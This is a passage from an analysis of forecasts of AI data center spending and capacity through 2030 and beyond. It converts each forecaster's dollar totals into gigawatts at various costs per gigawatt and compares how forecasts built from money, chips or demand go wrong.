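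Van Nieuwerburgh's $10.3 trillion for the United States is likewise more than the cost of the 183 GW due by 2032, which would be $7.5 trillion at $41 billion per gigawatt. The other $2.8 trillion would go to a further 118 GW that Van Nieuwerburgh expects to open later.

Those 118 GW would cost $4.8 trillion, so owners would have to pay 58% of the bill before the end of 2032. The buildings and power infrastructure come to about $1.5 trillion, and owners could plausibly pay for all of that in advance. The remaining $1.3 trillion would have to buy chips for about 45 GW, although companies normally buy chips only a few months before a site opens. Unless a very large share of the 118 GW opens early in 2033, something else probably accounts for part of the gap. It could be higher future prices, or spending to replace chips installed in 2025–2027, which would reach the end of a five-year life by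 2032.

Van Nieuwerburgh's March 2026 draft multiplied 200 GW by $41 billion per gigawatt to get $8.2 trillion. The September version has fewer gigawatts finished by 2032 at the same price per gigawatt, but 26% more investment. Forecast average spending rose from 2.8% to 3.6% of GDP, mostly because the September version includes money for unfinished sites.

Both versions apply the cost of an AI campus to every planned gigawatt. The 200 GW in the March draft covers announced and planned data centers of all kinds, on top of about 50 GW already installed in the United States. Some of the planned sites will hold cheaper, ordinary servers, and developers will abandon others.

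The International Energy Agency (IEA) is more conservative. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) reports its forecast of another $4 trillion of investment in buildings, chips and energy equipment such as transformers, grids and gas turbines. Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* gives the matching capacity forecast, which adds 120 GW by the end of the decade to today's 120 GW of data centers of all kinds, with three-quarters of the addition for AI. That is about $33 billion per gigawatt, which is low for a total that includes grids, though the non-AI quarter of the new capacity brings the average down.

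The $4 trillion is hard to reconcile with companies' spending plans. Spread over four years, it is $1 trillion a year, which is BofA's figure for 2026 with no growth afterward. SemiAnalysis expects more than 50 GW of new data centers in 2027 alone, over 40% of what the IEA expects by 2030. The IEA says shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment limit its forecast. Those shortages are real, but the forecast also requires spending to stop growing almost immediately, and Morgan Stanley expects the five largest US technology companies alone to spend $1.2 trillion in 2027.

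### Forecasts that start from chips or money

Lee and Greenbaum start from Wall Street's estimates of Nvidia's future data center revenue. They assume that Nvidia receives 75% of all spending on AI computing equipment, then add the cost of the buildings and power that the chips would need. Their total is $7.6 trillion between 2026 and 2031, including $1.58 trillion in 2030. They present it as a baseline for testing assumptions, not a forecast.

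Their model prices every chip as a Rubin GPU, at $80,500 and 3,000 watts, through 2031, so its hardware drift is zero by construction. It also keeps the price of buildings at $15 million per megawatt. Converting their $5.1 trillion of computing equipment gives:

$5.1 trillion ÷ $80,500 = 63 million GPUs

63 million × 3 kW = 190 GW of IT capacity

Lee and Greenbaum assume that existing sites will house 15% of the equipment in 2026 and 30% by 2031, so only about 143 GW of the 190 GW goes into new buildings. The 143 GW figure is the right one for grid planning, and the 190 GW figure is the right one for estimating computing power.

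The result depends heavily on the chip price. At Foxconn's $9.1 million per rack, a Rubin GPU costs about $126,000, and the same $5.1 trillion would buy only 121 GW. The price of buildings matters much less. Raising it from $15 million to $19 million per megawatt adds $573 billion, or about 8%, to the total.

In the forum post *Musings on Reported Cost of Compute*, Nesov (2025) estimated that a gigawatt of Nvidia-based capacity costs $10 billion to $15 billion for buildings, cooling and power, plus $30 billion to $35 billion for servers, networking and labor. The total of $40 billion to $50 billion covers most of the 2026 estimates for Blackwell and Rubin sites. The post doesn't show where most of its inputs come from, so this agreement is the main reason to trust it.

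Nesov also explained why news reports give such different prices for the same gigawatt:

| Reported price of 1 GW | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $10 billion | The buildings, cooling and power, or one year of an AI company's payments |
| $30 billion | The computing hardware, without labor |
| $45 billion | The whole site |
| $60 billion | A five-year contract between an AI company and a cloud provider |

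By this estimate, a $300 billion contract corresponds to about 5 GW, close to the 4.5 GW in OpenAI's agreement with Oracle. A $27 billion data center could have a capacity of 2 GW if its price excludes the computers.

In *Slowdown After 2028*, an earlier post, Nesov estimated the size of the largest AI training systems from spending. The hardware for such a system cost $4 billion to $5 billion in 2024 and $22 billion to $28 billion in 2026, or about 2.35 times as much each year. At that pace, it would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov considered $140 billion borderline plausible and $770 billion out of reach unless AI had become a transformative commercial success by then. At $30 billion to $35 billion of hardware per gigawatt, the 2028 system would need 4 to 5 GW and the 2030 system 22 to 26 GW.

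### Two older forecasts

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, forecast the largest training clusters in *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, part of his widely read 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He extended the growth in training compute, about half an order of magnitude (3.2 times) a year, to the end of the decade.

| Year | H100-equivalents | Cost | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
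| 2022 | 10,000 | $500 million | 10 MW |
| 2024 | 100,000 | Billions | 100 MW |
| 2026 | 1 million | Tens of billions | 1 GW |
| 2028 | 10 million | Hundreds of billions | 10 GW |
| 2030 | 100 million | Over $1 trillion | 100 GW |

The first row implies $50 billion per gigawatt and the last only a little over $10 billion, a fall of about 18% a year. The fall comes from Aschenbrenner's assumptions that computing speed per dollar would improve by about 35% a year while power stayed at 1 kW per H100-equivalent. These assumptions don't fit together well, because they make hardware cheaper per watt every year, whereas Nvidia's systems have become more expensive.

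The 2026 row was very accurate. The finished Abilene site has 1.2 GW and 1.0 million H100-equivalents, and at $30 billion to $41 billion per gigawatt it would cost $36 billion to $49 billion. The 2028 row looks too high for a single site, since Stargate's Shackelford County site should have only 2 GW and 4.2 million H100-equivalents by then. Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos (2026) say SpaceX is on track for about 10 GW by the end of 2027, but across many sites, and estimate a price of $50 billion per gigawatt.

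At that price, the trillion-dollar cluster of 2030 would have 20 GW instead of the 100 GW Aschenbrenner forecast, but it could still come close to his figure for computing speed. If new sites improve on Shackelford's 2.1 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt by 40% a year, a 20 GW cluster would hold about 80 million. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* extrapolated power use directly and projected 9 GW for the leading system in 2030.

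Aschenbrenner also forecast that the world would invest about $500 billion in AI in 2026. BofA's forecast was $1 trillion, but it includes ordinary data centers. Both forecasts for 2028 are about $2 trillion. For 2030, Aschenbrenner expected $8 trillion, almost three times BofA's forecast.

The compute forecast for AI 2027, which Romeo Dean wrote in April 2025, started from the supply of chips. Dean projected how many AI chips factories could make, then estimated the cost and power of each H100-equivalent. Dividing one by the other gives the cost per gigawatt:

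| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per H100-equivalent | $50,000 | $40,000 | $25,000 | $20,000 | $15,000 |
| Power per H100-equivalent | 1.3 kW | 1.0 kW | 0.75 kW | 0.70 kW | 0.55 kW |
| Implied cost per GW | $38 billion | $40 billion | $33 billion | $29 billion | $27 billion |
| Total AI power | 5 GW | 9 GW | 15 GW | 29 GW | 62 GW |

Dean expected chips to become cheaper faster than they became more energy-efficient, so the forecast implies that the cost per gigawatt falls 12% a year after 2024, but the actual cost has risen. At $50 billion per gigawatt, the $1 trillion that Dean expected companies to spend in 2027 would add only 20 GW, compared with 33 GW in the forecast.

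Much of the error is in the power estimate. Dean allowed 1.7 kW of data center power for each Blackwell GPU, while Epoch AI's estimate for Abilene is just under 3 kW. That would explain why the forecast was too high for computing power and too low for electricity. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put the world's AI computing power at around 20 million H100-equivalents in May 2026. Dean had expected 18 million at the end of 2025 and 40 million a year later, so the actual total was a few months behind. But judging by the sites in Epoch AI's database, AI data centers worldwide already have about 45 GW of capacity, well above the 29 GW that Dean expected by the end of 2026.

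According to a later forecast for Europe, the AI 2027 team's estimates reached 435 GW by 2030. Going from 62 GW to 435 GW in three years would cost about $19 trillion at $50 billion per gigawatt. BofA's figures imply about $7.5 trillion of spending in those years.

### How the starting point affects the errors

The table compares the forecasts by what each forecaster estimated first. The cost per gigawatt is total dollars divided by total gigawatts, so it includes spending on any replacement chips and unfinished sites.

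| Forecast | Starting point | Dollars | Gigawatts | Dollars per GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey, April 2025 | Demand for capacity | $5.2 trillion | 125 GW | $42 billion |
| Van Nieuwerburgh, September 2026 | Planned capacity | $10.3 trillion | 183 GW | $56 billion |
| IEA, November 2026 | Electricity use and capacity | $4 trillion | 120 GW | $33 billion |
| BofA, October 2026 | Spending | $2.93 trillion in 2030 | 60 GW at today's price | $49 billion |
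| Lee and Greenbaum, April 2026 | Chip sales | $7.6 trillion | 190 GW | $40 billion |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Growth in training compute | Over $1 trillion | 100 GW | Over $10 billion |
| AI 2027, April 2025 | Chip production | $1 trillion in 2027 | 33 GW | $30 billion |

*The AI Power Surge*, from the think tank CSIS, projects $2.35 trillion in spending and 83.7 GW of computing capacity in the United States by 2030 in its most aggressive case, or $28 billion per gigawatt.

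An error in the assumed cost per gigawatt leads to an error in capacity when a forecast starts from dollars, and in spending when it starts from gigawatts. Even if BofA's spending forecast is exactly right, the capacity bought in 2030 could be 34 GW or 87 GW, depending on the cost per gigawatt. The 31 GW that McKinsey expected the world to add in 2030 would cost $1.0 trillion if today's cost of $49 billion per gigawatt fell 9% a year, and $2.7 trillion if it rose 15% a year.

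The right correction to an outdated forecast depends on how the forecast was made. McKinsey predicted a need for 125 GW and estimated that meeting it would take $5.2 trillion. At $49 billion per gigawatt, that sum would buy 106 GW. But if the need is real, higher prices will raise the spending required. If lenders and shareholders refuse to fund the increase, the capacity forecast will be too high. The choice of correction therefore depends on whether money or demand will be the limit.

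Chip-based forecasts use separate conversions for price and power, so they can get one right and the other wrong. Dean's forecast puts 2026 spending at $600 billion, close to what the four largest hyperscalers will invest in AI, but its power figure is too low.

Starting from gigawatts avoids the cost drift, but demand is no easier to predict than prices. The research firm BloombergNEF expects US data centers to need 194 GW by 2035, according to Knight in *Data centers on track to consume 20% of US power by 2035*. That is 83% more than it forecast seven months earlier, a change of 0.60 on the logarithmic scale. Analysts' forecasts of hyperscalers' 2026 spending moved by 0.41 over a similar period, but were for only one year ahead.

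### Replacement after 2030

Dollar totals become harder to convert into gigawatts the further ahead they go, because more of the money pays for replacements. ITPro's *Analysts ponder whether big tech is 'overbuilding' as AI infrastructure projects accelerate* reports that McKinsey now expects US data centers to need 121 GW of IT capacity by 2030, with demand growing about 27% a year until then. McKinsey expects slower growth after that, partly because owners will put more efficient chips into existing sites instead of building new ones.

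The consulting firm PwC has a forecast that runs to 2050. Tom's Hardware's *AI data center investment projected to hit $32 trillion by 2050* reports that PwC expects $31.6 trillion of spending on AI data centers, with operators buying new GPUs and related equipment every four to six years. Dividing that by $49 billion gives 645 GW, which is far too many. A gigawatt built in 2026 with five-year equipment would need five sets of it by 2050:

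$10.8 billion + 5 × $38.2 billion = $202 billion

If the whole industry were built at the start, $31.6 trillion would pay for 156 GW. Sites that open later need fewer replacements before 2050, so the actual figure is between 156 and 645 GW. PwC's total alone isn't enough to narrow that range.

Forecasts of US capacity after 2030 also disagree about how far construction will slow. Van Nieuwerburgh's 183 GW, added to the roughly 50 GW already installed, would give the United States over 230 GW by 2032. BloombergNEF's new forecast, though much higher than its previous one, is 194 GW by 2035. If BloombergNEF is right, many of the sites in Van Nieuwerburgh's pipeline will open late or never.
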